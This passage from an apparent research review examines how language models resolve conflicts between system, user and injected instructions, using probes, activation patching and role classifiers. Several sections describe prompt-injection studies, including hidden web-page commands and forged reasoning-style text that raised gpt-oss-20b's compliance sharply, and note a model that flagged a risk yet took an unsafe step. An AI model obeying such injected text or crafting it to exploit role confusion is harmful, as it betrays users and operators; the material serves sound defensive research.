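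*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how far ahead linear probes could predict tokens in ordinary text, using three models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no longer clearly better than a baseline that used only token frequency. The test was a negative control for a study of rhyming, where the model may plan further ahead, so the limit may not hold for conflict trials.

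One way to test whether a probe detects more than the model's next word is to measure its accuracy only on conflicts that can't easily be settled in the first few words, such as whether to use a keyword frequently or never, or how varied the vocabulary should be. Good accuracy on those conflicts would be evidence that it does. Another test is to compare the probe with a baseline that receives the metadata and the first token the model actually writes. Neither Zeng nor Balp-Straffon and colleagues report either test.

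*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) looks for properties of the whole response, such as its length, in the activations for the prompt, and treats any non-trivial success as a sign that the model plans its response. When two instructions ask for different lengths, predicting the response's length would be enough to predict which instruction wins, as long as we know which one asked for which length. But concluding that the model plans requires a baseline, because the question alone often makes clear whether its answer will be long.

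### Transfer to other kinds of conflict

If a model had one general signal for "the system instruction wins", a probe trained on formatting conflicts should also work on conflicts about language or style. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b by training covariance-corrected probes on one category of constraint and applying them to the others.

| Model | Same category, mean | Other categories, mean | Other categories, range |
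|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.42 to 0.67 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, average transfer between categories was exactly at chance, and some probes predicted the wrong winner more often than the right one. These results are hard to reconcile with a single linear signal shared by all conflicts. They would be expected if the probes had learned which outputs the model tends to produce, or which words it is about to write, since these differ between categories.

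Accuracy within a category is 0.65 to 0.68, far below the 0.93 to 0.95 that the same method reached on all conflicts together. Smaller training sets probably explain part of the drop. Part of the pooled accuracy may also come from telling the categories apart, which would help if the system instruction wins more often in some categories than in others.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?*, presented at an ICLR 2026 event, reaches a more favourable conclusion about injected instructions. It applies linear probes to each layer on a benchmark with added payloads, the instructions an attacker wants the model to carry out. According to the abstract, the activations show whether the model carries out the original task or the injected one, and this signal generalises across models, attack templates, payloads and existing benchmarks. Transfer to new payloads would be evidence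 that the probe does not just recognise particular outputs. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the probe reads the activations before or during the response, because the two tasks lead to different text.

### Predicting whether an injected instruction will win

Several groups have studied the same question for practical reasons. A filter that blocks every prompt containing an injected instruction also blocks many prompts that the model would have handled correctly, so it helps to know in advance which injections will succeed.

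Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained two linear probes for this purpose, one for whether a prompt contains an injection and one for whether the model will follow it. The probes read attention patterns and not the residual stream. For each attention head, the input is

ρ = S(instruction) / (S(instruction) + S(data) + ε),

where the two S terms are the shares of attention that the last prompt token pays to the developer's instruction and to the data, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the instruction and 10% to the data has a ρ of about 0.75.

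The second probe, trained to predict which attacks would succeed, learned only from prompts that contain an injection. Every training example therefore had a conflict, so the probe could not learn merely to detect one. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that the first probe detected injections perfectly in all six models, with an AUC of 1.000, but its score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.707. The second probe averaged 0.953 on that task. The two probes also relied on different parts of the model. In Qwen3-8B, the first typically used about 10 attention heads and the second 100 to 300.

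This is good evidence that noticing an injected instruction and following it leave different traces in the model's activations. But the 0.953 needs the same scrutiny as the figures for system-user conflicts. In one task, Qwen3-8B followed 265 of 500 injections under one of the weaker instruction templates and none under the two strongest. A probe trained across templates could raise its score a lot by recognising the template, so it should be compared with a classifier given the template and the type of attack.

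Gupta and Tembey compared five existing methods on 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two models. PIShield, a linear probe trained to detect injections at the last prompt token, was better at flagging failed attacks than successful ones. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its AUC was 0.898 for failed attacks and 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts away from the original instruction, showed the opposite pattern, with an AUC of 0.691 for failed attacks and 0.949 for successful ones. Blatant attacks may be easy both to detect and to resist, which would explain PIShield's result. The successful and failed attacks also differed in wording, so the comparison can't show that attention made the attacks succeed.

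It seems harder to predict whether an injected instruction will succeed than to detect that one is present. Gupta and Tembey cite figures for Qwen3-8B from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), where probes reached an AUC of 0.959 to 0.976 for the presence of an injection and 0.825 to 0.891 for its success.

### Encoded and used information

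A probe that passed all these controls would show that the activations contain information about which instruction will win, but the model might not use that information when it writes its response. For example, an attention head could copy the information to the last prompt token, where a probe can read it, while the later layers rely on something else.

A probe's accuracy shows that a property is encoded in a model's activations, but not that the model needs it. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a property from the activations and checked whether the model's behaviour changed. Belinkov's review of probing also describes this gap as one of the method's main limits. If a probe fails, that shows only that this kind of probe couldn't find the property at that layer and position.

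In a 2026 study of Qwen3-8B cited by Gupta and Tembey, the probe correctly flagged an injection in 634 turns. In 47.0% of these, the model explicitly identified the risk in its text but then failed to take a defensive action. The information was readable in both the activations and the text, but it didn't keep the model from taking an unsafe step.

*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) uses interventions to locate representations of instructions that affect what a model does. It finds that these representations are linearly separable but interact with the rest of the model in a non-linear way. They appear to select which pathways the later layers use to carry out a task. A linear probe could therefore find information that the model uses, but the probe's direction could still be a poor guide to the effect of changing activations along it.

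## At which layer and token is the choice made?

Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three linear probes to Llama-3.1-8B to predict the winner of the same conflict trials. The difference-of-means probe is most accurate at layer 14, logistic regression at layer 20 and the covariance-corrected means at layer 26. If each peak marked where the model makes the choice, the model would make the same choice at three different layers. The peaks differ because a probe's accuracy depends on how researchers fit it as well as on the model.

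The first layer at which a probe can decode the outcome, the layer at which it does so most accurately, and the last layer at which changing the activations still changes the answer can all be different. Suppose attention heads in layer 9 bring information about which instruction wins to the last prompt token, layers 10 to 24 strengthen it, and the MLP block in layer 18 uses it to raise the score of an opening bracket. A probe could decode the winner from layer 9 onwards and would be most accurate at layer 24. Removing the information at layer 12 would change the answer, but removing it at layer 20 would not, because layer 18 has already raised the bracket's score.

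Probes can find the first two of these layers. Finding the last one takes an experiment that changes the activations.

### Activation patching on a conflict trial

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. On the photosynthesis conflict it could work like this:

1. Run the model on a donor prompt, in which the system demands prose and the user demands JSON, and save the activations. Suppose the model obeys the user and writes JSON.
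2. Run it on a recipient prompt with the swapped assignment, in which the system demands JSON and the user demands prose. Suppose it obeys the user again and writes prose.
3. Run the recipient prompt a second time, but replace the activation at one layer and one position with the donor's. The later layers carry on from the replaced activation.
4. Check whether the model now writes JSON.

Repeating this over many pairs of prompts gives the flip rate:

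FlipRate(ℓ, M) = (1/N) Σ 1[patched answer = donor's answer],

where ℓ is the layer, M is the set of patched positions, N is the number of pairs, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 150 of 200 recipients switch to the donor's answer, the flip rate is 0.75.

If the patch switched the recipient from prose to JSON in this example, it would have carried something about the format. The switch would not be evidence that the patch carried the winner, because the user won in both runs and a patch that carried only "the user wins" would leave the recipient writing prose. The predictions reverse in a second pairing, where both runs produce JSON but different sources win. There, a patch that carried only the winner would change the output, while one that carried only the format would leave it as JSON. The recipient in that pairing could be a prompt whose system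 message is worded strongly enough to win.

| Donor | Recipient, unpatched | If the patch carries the winner | If the patch carries the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| writes JSON, user wins | writes prose, user wins | still prose | JSON |
| writes JSON, user wins | writes JSON, system wins | prose | still JSON |

Which layer is informative in a plot of flip rate by layer depends on the token being patched. At the last prompt token, copying the activation after the final layer always transfers the donor's first word, because the model computes that word from that activation alone, so the informative layer is the first one at which patching works. At the tokens of an instruction, copying activations before the first layer amounts to rewording the prompt, so the informative layer is the last one at which patching works.

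### When the instruction's own tokens stop mattering

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2025) measures flip rates in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each prompt contains only one instruction, so no instructions conflict. The model has to look up a field in a short record, name the person who wanted to go to a given place, or give the first or last letter of a word. The donor and recipient prompts differ only in a keyword. For example, one asks for the "glyph" in a record and the other for the "fruit", which changes the answer from "sigma" to "orange".

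When Pola and Balasubramanian patched the keyword's tokens, the flip rate was high in the early layers and then dropped to near zero. They call the layer before the drop the onset, and interpret it as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. The onset's depth varied between tasks and models. In the 8B model, patching the last prompt token instead caused almost no flips before the onset and more after it. Information about the keyword therefore seems to move from the keyword's tokens towards the end of the prompt.

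It is less clear that the answer is settled at this point. Pola and Balasubramanian also tried tasks with an extra step, such as finding the selected field and then returning the first letter of its value, and the onset stayed at about the same depth. They take this to mean that the model has worked out what to do by the onset and does it in later layers. If so, the model reaches the answer after the onset, perhaps well after.

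The way Pola and Balasubramanian located the onset limits the result further. They fitted a step to each curve, with one average before the break and another after it. Such a fit returns a break even when the decline is steady. For example, if the flip rates over six layers were 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.0, the best break would fall after the third layer. The curves for the one-step tasks do look abrupt, but Pola and Balasubramanian describe the curves for the two-step tasks as tapering off.

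The control experiment patched tokens from the content of the prompt, which is identical in both runs, and found a flip rate of zero at every layer. In the paper's example prompts, the content comes before the keyword, so the activations at those positions are the same in both runs and patching them changes nothing. The zero flip rate confirms that the code works, but it can't show whether an equally large unrelated change would also flip answers.

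A conflict trial would have one onset for each instruction, but finding both would not show where the model compares the instructions. The comparison could happen at the user's tokens, which can draw on the system message, and the result could then move to the last prompt token. Or the last prompt token could collect information about each instruction separately, and the model could compare them in later layers.

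### Where the model stores an instruction

*Patches of Nonlinearity* tests whether a model summarises an instruction before it processes the material the instruction applies to. The experiments use OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at three stages of training: the base model, after fine-tuning on instructions, and after further training on preferences.

In one task, the donor prompt contains an instruction to state whether an animal can fly, followed by the animal's name. The recipient prompt has a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, followed by the same animal. The researchers copy the donor's activation at the last token of the instruction, a full stop or colon, into the filler's position. They then measure how much the reciprocal rank of the correct answer changes (1 if the model ranks it first, 1/2 if second, and so on).

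Patching in a single activation from the end of the instruction often helps, which supports the idea that the model stores a summary there. Patching two layers together sometimes helps much more. In the 1B base model, patching layers 4 and 8 raised the reciprocal rank by 0.17 on the flying task. The tenth-best setting raised it by 0.05, and neither layer alone is in the top ten, so their separate effects add up to about 0.11 at most. The paper calls it superadditivity when the combined effect exceeds this sum.

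A flip rate near zero is weak evidence that a layer plays no part in the choice. Later tokens can attend to the patched position at every layer, and a patch at one layer changes only what they read there from that layer on. If the model needs information from two depths, patching each layer separately could make both look unimportant.

Superadditivity is less general than the paper suggests. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, patching layer 3 alone raised the reciprocal rank by 0.14 on an antonym task, as much as patching any pair of layers. The paper reports that the combined effect is significantly larger than the sum of the separate effects for all models and tasks. But its significance tests include entries that "pair" a layer with itself, such as layer 3 here, and these are overwhelmingly significant too. A positive effect can't be larger than twice itself, so the tests must be measuring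 something else. On four harder BigBench tasks, no setting noticeably raised the reciprocal rank in that model.

The best layers also differ between tasks, so no one layer holds the summary for every task, even with a single instruction. In the instruction-tuned 1B model, which has 16 layers numbered from 0, the best layers include layer 3 for antonyms, layers 3 and 7 for flying, and layers 5 and 13 for naming an animal's colour.

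A separate analysis traces which attention paths lead from each token to the correct answer. In most tasks, more of these paths start at the instruction's last token than at any other token. The flying task is an exception because its instruction has two sentences, the second of which asks for "yes" or "no". In that task, the largest number of paths start at the full stop after the first sentence. The model seems to form a summary as soon as it has a complete instruction.

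If models treat system prompts in the same way, they form the summary of a system instruction before they process the user's message. The summary can represent what the instruction requires, but not whether the model will follow it over a conflicting user instruction.

### Probes trained at one position and tested at another

If a model represents the winner along the same direction wherever the information appears, a probe trained at one token should also work at another. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Covariance-corrected probes trained at the last token of the system message reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.47 to 0.53 at other positions, and probes trained at those positions did just as poorly at the system-message token. Probes remained accurate at the position where they were trained.

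This does not rule out a single stable "winner" direction, because the probe reads the end of the system message, before the user's instruction appears. Balp-Straffon and colleagues appear to find high accuracy at that token, but a probe that predicts the winner there must rely on something else, such as which demand the system prompt makes and how it words it. We would expect that probe's direction to fail later, when a real conflict exists, whether or not later positions share a direction.

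A probe can also transfer poorly between two positions that share a direction. Suppose that at one token the projections are −1 when the user wins and +1 when the system wins, so the probe's threshold is 0. At another token every projection is 5 higher, so they are 4 and 6. The direction still separates the outcomes perfectly, but the probe assigns every trial to the system and gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5. This can happen in practice, because activations at different tokens often have different averages. Measuring transfer with AUC would avoid the problem, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

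The result is therefore evidence against a direction that already encodes which instruction will win at the end of the system message and keeps the same meaning and threshold throughout. It provides little evidence about whether a stable direction exists from the last prompt token onwards. To test that, one would compare the last prompt token with the first few generated tokens, using a measure that ignores shifts in the average.

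### How far a system prompt changes the activations

Instead of looking for the winner, one can ask at which layers a system prompt changes the activations at all. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, did this for 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 questions with each of 20 system prompts and with no system prompt, and compared the activations layer by layer using centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

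CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y are tables of activations with one row per token, X from one version of the prompt and Y from the other. Each column's average is subtracted from its entries, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens are arranged the same way relative to one another in both tables, apart from a rotation or a change of overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

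Usama and Chang count a layer as changed if its average CKA is below 0.95, and call the share of changed layers the penetration depth. It ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Among the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, prompts that set a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, and prompts that set an output format changed 44.5%. Safety instructions changed 7.3%, close to the 4.9% for near-empty prompts such as "You are an AI".

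In those 14 models, a linear probe could identify the type of system prompt at every layer, including many where CKA hardly changed. Its average accuracy was 97.8%, where chance was 21%. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions without acting on them deeply.

CKA can't establish the second half of that conclusion. The calculation subtracts the average of each column, so adding the same vector to every token leaves CKA at exactly 1. A steering vector is added in this way, and it can change behaviour considerably. Usama and Chang suggest that safety prompts may work by moving activations along a single direction related to refusal. If so, CKA could miss much of the effect.

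They also used patching to check that the changed layers matter. On ten coding questions, they replaced activations at either the five most changed or the five least changed layers with those from runs without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, patching the most changed layers had a larger effect on the share of output lines that looked like code. In the three largest models, the effect was above 0.42, against less than 0.03 for the least changed layers. But at the least changed layers, the replacement activations are nearly the same as the originals, so a small effect is almost guaranteed. A fairer control would make an equally large change at those layers.

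The steepest drop in CKA also occurred at different depths in different models. It was within the first 6% of the layers in Mistral-7B and InternLM-2.5-7B, and within the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma-2 and OLMo-2. A layer number found in Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be of little use in another model, even if the two respond similarly to a system prompt.

### Is there a single point of commitment?

The strongest evidence for a decision layer comes from *Continuous Representations, Discrete Commitment* (2026), a preprint about the mismatch between the gradual change that probes show across layers and the sudden changes in behaviour that patching shows. It reports the effects of swapping residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In all three models, swaps below a threshold layer, 62 to 71% of the way through the network, had almost no effect, while swaps at or above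 it flipped the output at once.

In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B, the same range would fall at about layers 20 to 23, well after layer 10, where Zeng's probe accuracy leveled off. If the threshold also held on conflict trials, a probe could predict the outcome about ten layers before swaps began to change it. Results from three small models are not enough to assume that the threshold would hold there.

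The preferred answer can flip suddenly even if the choice builds up gradually across layers. Suppose each layer adds 1 to the score of JSON relative to prose, starting from −5. The preferred answer switches when the total passes zero, although every layer contributed equally. The preprint partly answers this objection, since it reports a large shift in the margin between the answers as well as a change in the preferred one. But a jump at one token position might only show the layer at which information arrives there. The keyword experiments suggest that the same information may already have been affecting the outcome from another token.

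*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes the choice as a process with two phases, in which a model first gathers the available options and then reasons among them. The paper uses a trained readout that turns the activations at each layer into a ranking of likely next tokens. On a multiple-choice question, the second phase begins at the first layer where A, B, C and D fill the top four places in that ranking.

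This layer matched the transition seen in patching experiments in GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. When Llama3-8B classified text as positive or negative, its middle layers also ranked "neutral" highly, although it wasn't an option. On a conflict trial, a model might similarly raise the scores of openings for both JSON and prose first, and only later favour one. Probes for the available formats and for the winning format would then succeed at different depths.

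The model could also store several copies of the information. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes that claim in its title about recalling facts, a different task. If the model stored the winner redundantly at several tokens, patching one of them might leave the answer unchanged, and researchers would have to patch several at once to see an effect.

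When instructions conflict, a model seems more likely to make its choice gradually, across multiple layers and tokens, than at a single point. Information about an instruction moves between positions, some effects need two layers at once, and the best layer depends on the task and the model. But these findings come from prompts with a single instruction, so the swapped-assignment experiment could still show a sharp transition if someone ran it on real conflicts.

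### After the first token

A model runs through all its layers again for each token it writes, and each time it can attend to both instructions. So even a clear commitment at the last prompt token would cover only the next token. If the instructions conflict over whether to answer in JSON, that token may be enough, because a response that opens with a bracket will most likely continue as JSON whatever happened inside the model. If they conflict over whether to use a keyword often or never, the model can follow either instruction in each new sentence.

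To test whether a model stores a lasting choice or just follows its opening words, researchers could run two interventions on the same trials. In the first, they would patch activations only at the last prompt token and let the model write the full response. In the second, they would leave the activations alone and insert the first word of the opposite answer. If the inserted word changed the rest of the response as often as the patch did, researchers would not need to assume that the model stored a choice beyond the text itself.

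Direct evidence about later tokens is thin. Pola and Balasubramanian used single-token answers and left out written reasoning. Usama and Chang measured CKA only while the model processed the prompt, and left open how it changes as the model writes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues probed generated tokens, but their best result for Qwen2.5-7B comes from the end of a finished response.

The result for gpt-oss-20b is more interesting because the best probe read layer 15 at the first generated token, before the model's written reasoning, and still clearly beat the metadata baseline. Much of the outcome is therefore predictable before the model writes down its reasons. This is equally consistent with two explanations: the reasoning may carry out a choice the model has already made, or it may determine which source the model follows but usually reach the same result for a given kind of prompt. Editing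 the reasoning midway to favour the other source would show whether the final answer follows the edited text or still matches the earlier prediction.

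## Does the model track who is speaking or how the text sounds?

To apply the instruction hierarchy, a model has to identify the source of each instruction. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a sentence telling readers to reply in French. A model that correctly ranks users above tool output might still reply in French because it misclassifies the sentence as part of the user's message. Another model might classify the sentence correctly as tool output and follow it anyway. The responses are the same, so, as Ye and colleagues point out, behaviour alone can't show whether a model misidentified the source or failed to apply the ranking. Training a model to rank sources better won't help if it misidentifies them.

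Zeng's probes can't separate these failures either, because they are trained on labels that record which instruction the model followed. Ye and colleagues instead trained probes to predict the role tag around a piece of text, then applied them to text whose style doesn't match its tag. They conclude that models infer the source mainly from how the text sounds, and they call this role confusion.

### Training a probe on tags alone

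Because style and tag go together in ordinary conversations, Ye and colleagues trained their probes on neutral web text, wrapping every passage in each of the five role tags in turn. They used 250 passages for each model, giving 1,250 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Ye and colleagues controlled separately for position, because some chat templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's turn, which makes the final answer start later in the sequence. They placed random filler of varying length in the reasoning slot before the assistant text, and matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

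They then fitted one probe per layer to the activations of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tag tokens themselves. For a token with activation h, the probability of role r is

P(r) = exp(wᵣ·h + bᵣ) / (the sum of exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) over all roles k),

where each role has its own weights w and constant b. The token's Userness is the probability of the user role. Systemness, Assistantness and Toolness work the same way, and CoTness, named after "chain of thought", is the probability of the reasoning role. The probabilities add up to 1, and there is no option for "none of these", so even text without any tag gets a role.

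Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages it wasn't trained on and also identified the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

### When style and tag disagree

The first test used a conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues ran the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside one pair of user tags. The table gives the average score of each kind of text for its original role, at a middle layer.

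| Text and score | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text, CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User text, Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant text, Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags barely changed the scores, although the probes had learned only from tags. When all the text was in user tags, the reasoning text had a Userness of just 2%.

"Style" is an imprecise word for what remains without the tags, because the conversation also keeps its original order of question, reasoning and answer. The model processes the whole conversation in one pass, so it could recognise the reasoning partly from its position after the question. Shuffling the turns would show how much of the score depends on order.

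A larger test covered four models and 200 conversations. Ye and colleagues kept the human messages but had each model write its own replies, so the assistant text was in that model's voice. They then compared correctly tagged conversations with versions placed entirely inside tool tags.

| Model | Userness of user text, user tags | Userness of user text, tool tags | Toolness of user text, tool tags |
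|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Userness in the third column stayed at 76 to 88%, whereas it would be close to zero if the tag determined it. The models' own replies still had an Assistantness of 85 to 98% inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern across layers.

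The tags still have some effect, since Userness fell in all four models, by 3 to 12 points. Probabilities near 100% can make a larger effect on the underlying scores look small. Suppose each tag adds 2 to its own role's score, a reasoning style adds 6 to the reasoning score, and everything else is 0. Moving neutral text from reasoning tags to user tags then lowers its CoTness from 65% to 9%, while moving reasoning-style text lowers it only from 99.9% to 97.5%, although the tags change the scores by the same amount in both cases. The results therefore support the claim that style outweighs tags, but not the stronger claim by Ye and colleagues that the model ignores the tag. Their layer-by-layer curves fit the assumption that tags and style add to the scores separately, since untagged text often scores between the correctly and wrongly tagged versions.

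The best evidence on reasoning text also comes from a favourable case, gpt-oss-20b. In their June 2026 write-up, Ye and colleagues say that every model they tried separated user from assistant text well along linear directions, but that fewer separated reasoning text well. They report that gpt-oss-20b was unusually good at separating all the roles.

### Position and the system role

System prompts have no single style, but they nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues tested whether position affects Systemness the way style affects the other scores. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100.

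Untagged text at the very beginning had a Systemness close to 100%, which fell almost steadily with distance from the start. The real system prompt scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. Even when the system prompt came first, its Systemness dropped quickly from token to token. Ye and colleagues use this to explain why long system prompts lose priority. They also use it to explain why swapping instructions between the system and user roles often leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, since in their view the model doesn't detect the swap.

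That last step is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of a closely related model. In *Position, Role or Label?*, gpt-oss-120b obeyed a policy at the end of the prompt far more often when it was a developer message than when the same wording appeared as labelled user text. The tag must have affected the computation somehow, even late in the prompt.

The model may store the role at the tag tokens rather than in every word that follows. Attention heads at the last prompt token could then look up the tag. The role probes read only the words between the tags, so they would not detect this. A system message in the middle of a shuffled conversation is also unusual input. Ye and colleagues leave other models to future work because developers train system prompts in different ways.

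### From role scores to obedience

To test whether role scores are related to what the model does, Ye and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page in which they had hidden an unauthorised command. They kept the command's wording the same but wrote 212 versions of the text around it, some of which implied that the command came from a different source. They then measured the average Userness of the command's tokens before the model responded.

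Over 1,000 attempts, the model complied 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. This design is stronger than comparing different commands, because a more persuasive or familiar command can't explain the difference.

The surrounding text could still affect compliance in some way unrelated to perceived role, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the source each version implied. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, with a standard error of 1.30. Among versions that implied the same source, a command with 10 points more Userness therefore had about 1.8 times the odds of success (exp(0.601) ≈ 1.8), with a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 2.4. The standard error accounts for many attempts reusing the same version. This matters because the 1,000 attempts contain at most 212 distinct contexts for the command, ignoring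 which page was used.

The relation looks similar for text that resembles the model's own reasoning. Across 626 attempts, compliance was 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite such text in plainer language while keeping its argument, average compliance across six models fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting also lowered the text's average CoTness in gpt-oss-20b from 79% to 29%.

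But the 626 attempts combine two groups, the original texts and the plain rewrites. If one group has high CoTness and high success and the other is low on both, the pooled data will show a steep rise even if CoTness predicts nothing within either group. Mogford, a security tester who repeated the experiments on gpt-oss-20b, found that CoTness no longer predicted success once style was held fixed. One of the original authors, commenting online as charlescye, suggested that CoTness varies too little within a style to predict anything. He considers the fixed-command experiment a cleaner test, and in that experiment Userness predicted success even among versions that implied the same source.

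A high Userness score does not guarantee that a model will obey the text. In a separate test with 100 web pages, gpt-oss-20b complied with 26% of ordinary injected commands, while the other models, including gpt-oss-120b, complied with at most 2%. Yet user-style text in tool tags had almost the same Userness in the two gpt-oss models, 88% and 85%. The comparison is rough because those scores come from chat messages, not the injected commands, but it suggests that something besides perceived role accounts for the difference between the two models. Ye and colleagues think the more resistant models have memorised what common attacks look like.

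Such memorisation can depend on style. According to the June 2026 write-up, the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but apparently because they have learned to discount reasoning that doesn't sound like their own.

Gupta and Tembey looked for the same link in two other models. They trained role probes on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B and used Systemness to distinguish prompts with injected instructions from harmless ones.

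| Model | AUC, attacks that succeeded | AUC, attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.802 | 0.757 |

In both models, successful attacks stood out more on Systemness than failed ones, as expected if role confusion were at work. Gupta and Tembey call this use of the probes exploratory and warn that wording or length could explain the difference. Length is a particular concern because position strongly affected Systemness in gpt-oss-20b. They also strengthened some failed attacks until they worked, which produced 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. Those edits could have raised Systemness directly, although the gap between successful and failed attacks is smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, where only 53 of 800 successes came from such edits.

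Role scores also partly predict how gpt-oss-20b resolves ordinary conflicts between system and user. Ye and colleagues used the ratio of Systemness to Userness to predict whether the model would follow the user on 160 conflict prompts from *Control Illusion*. The AUC was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a baseline that used the number of tokens, 0.60 for one that used the size of the activations and 0.52 for shuffled labels. With so few prompts, the uncertainty in the AUC is about 0.08 either way if the two outcomes were equally common.

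None of these baselines were given information about which constraints were in conflict or which source each constraint came from. With that kind of information, the metadata baseline of Balp-Straffon and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77 for the same model on another benchmark. The role scores may therefore reflect differences between the constraints, such as how much each one's wording sounds like a system prompt. Testing this would require a similar metadata baseline.

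### What a high score says about the model

Ye and colleagues infer what the model believes from the probe's score. They conclude that the model has one internal feature for "this is my reasoning", activated by both style and tags, because both change the same score. They qualify this considerably in a footnote, where they describe the feature as the "same up to overlapping linear projections".

A probe can treat a reasoning tag and a reasoning style as the same feature even when a later layer can tell them apart. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the probe's direction is w = (1, 0), the tag adds (2, 0) to a token's activation, and the style adds (3, 4). The probe's reading rises by 2 for the tag and by 3 for the style, so the style looks like a stronger case of the same thing. But a later layer that reads the second coordinate gets 0 for the tag and 4 for the style.

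Training a probe on neutral text stops it from using style to guess the tag, but the direction it learns can still respond to style. Reasoning-like text is rare in web passages, so a direction that also responds to such text barely increases the probe's training error.

Requiring probes to work on real conversations may even favour overlap, by selecting probes on which style and tags have similar effects. Style and tag agree in a correctly tagged conversation, so a probe passes if style pushes its score towards the right role, but may fail if style pushes it towards a wrong one.

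Still, the overlap is unlikely to be an accident. Reasoning text raises CoTness, user text raises Userness, and assistant text raises Assistantness, which would be surprising if style moved the scores arbitrarily. Mogford estimated that about 95% of the difference between reasoning-style text and its plain rewrites lies outside the directions the role probes use. Five roles span only four independent directions in a space of 2,880 dimensions, so a random difference would have only about 0.1% of its squared length inside them. If Mogford's estimate also refers to squared length, the remaining 5% is far more than chance would produce. Most of the difference should lie outside these directions anyway, because a rewrite also changes many things that have nothing to do with role.

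Tags and style could share a direction because both help predict what comes next. Reasoning-like words become more likely after a reasoning tag, and also after several sentences of reasoning. A probe could detect this prediction in both cases. A high CoTness would then mean that similar text is likely to follow, not that the model treats the text as its own conclusion. The comment by charlescye is more cautious than the paper, describing the probe directions as downstream measurements of the role feature and not as the vector that causes the behaviour. Testing whether perceived role causes compliance at all requires interventions.

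Another difficulty is that the probe's role probabilities must add up to 1, so it has no way to classify text as user text quoted in tool output. When tool tags surround an entire conversation, the result resembles a chat log that a tool has retrieved. A person who knew the log came from a tool could still tell which lines the user wrote, and a model might likewise represent both the apparent speaker and the channel through which the text arrived. A Userness of 88% therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost the information about the tool tag or kept it along some other direction.

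A second set of probes could separate these two possibilities. Researchers would take real user messages, reasoning and assistant replies, wrap every passage in every tag, and train probes on this mixture to predict the tag. Style would again be useless for guessing the tag, but it would vary widely in the training data, so the probes would have to find directions that work across styles. If they could recover the tool tag when the text inside it is user-style, the true source would be present in the activations, and the failure would lie in how the model uses it. If they failed at every layer, including at the last prompt token, there would be much stronger evidence that the model loses track of the source.

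## Can steering change which instruction wins?

Adding a vector to a model's activations can change which instruction it follows. On four conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the rate at which the model followed the system prompt from about 13% to 53%, counting only coherent responses. But a vector that just makes the model write plain prose would also raise this rate whenever the system prompt asks for prose. Swapping the system and user instructions can separate a preference for prose from a preference for the system prompt, and the results so far are mixed.

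*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) computes the steering vector for a single instruction as the difference in activations between inputs with and without that instruction. A conflict trial contains two instructions, so researchers need a different comparison.

### A vector from social consensus

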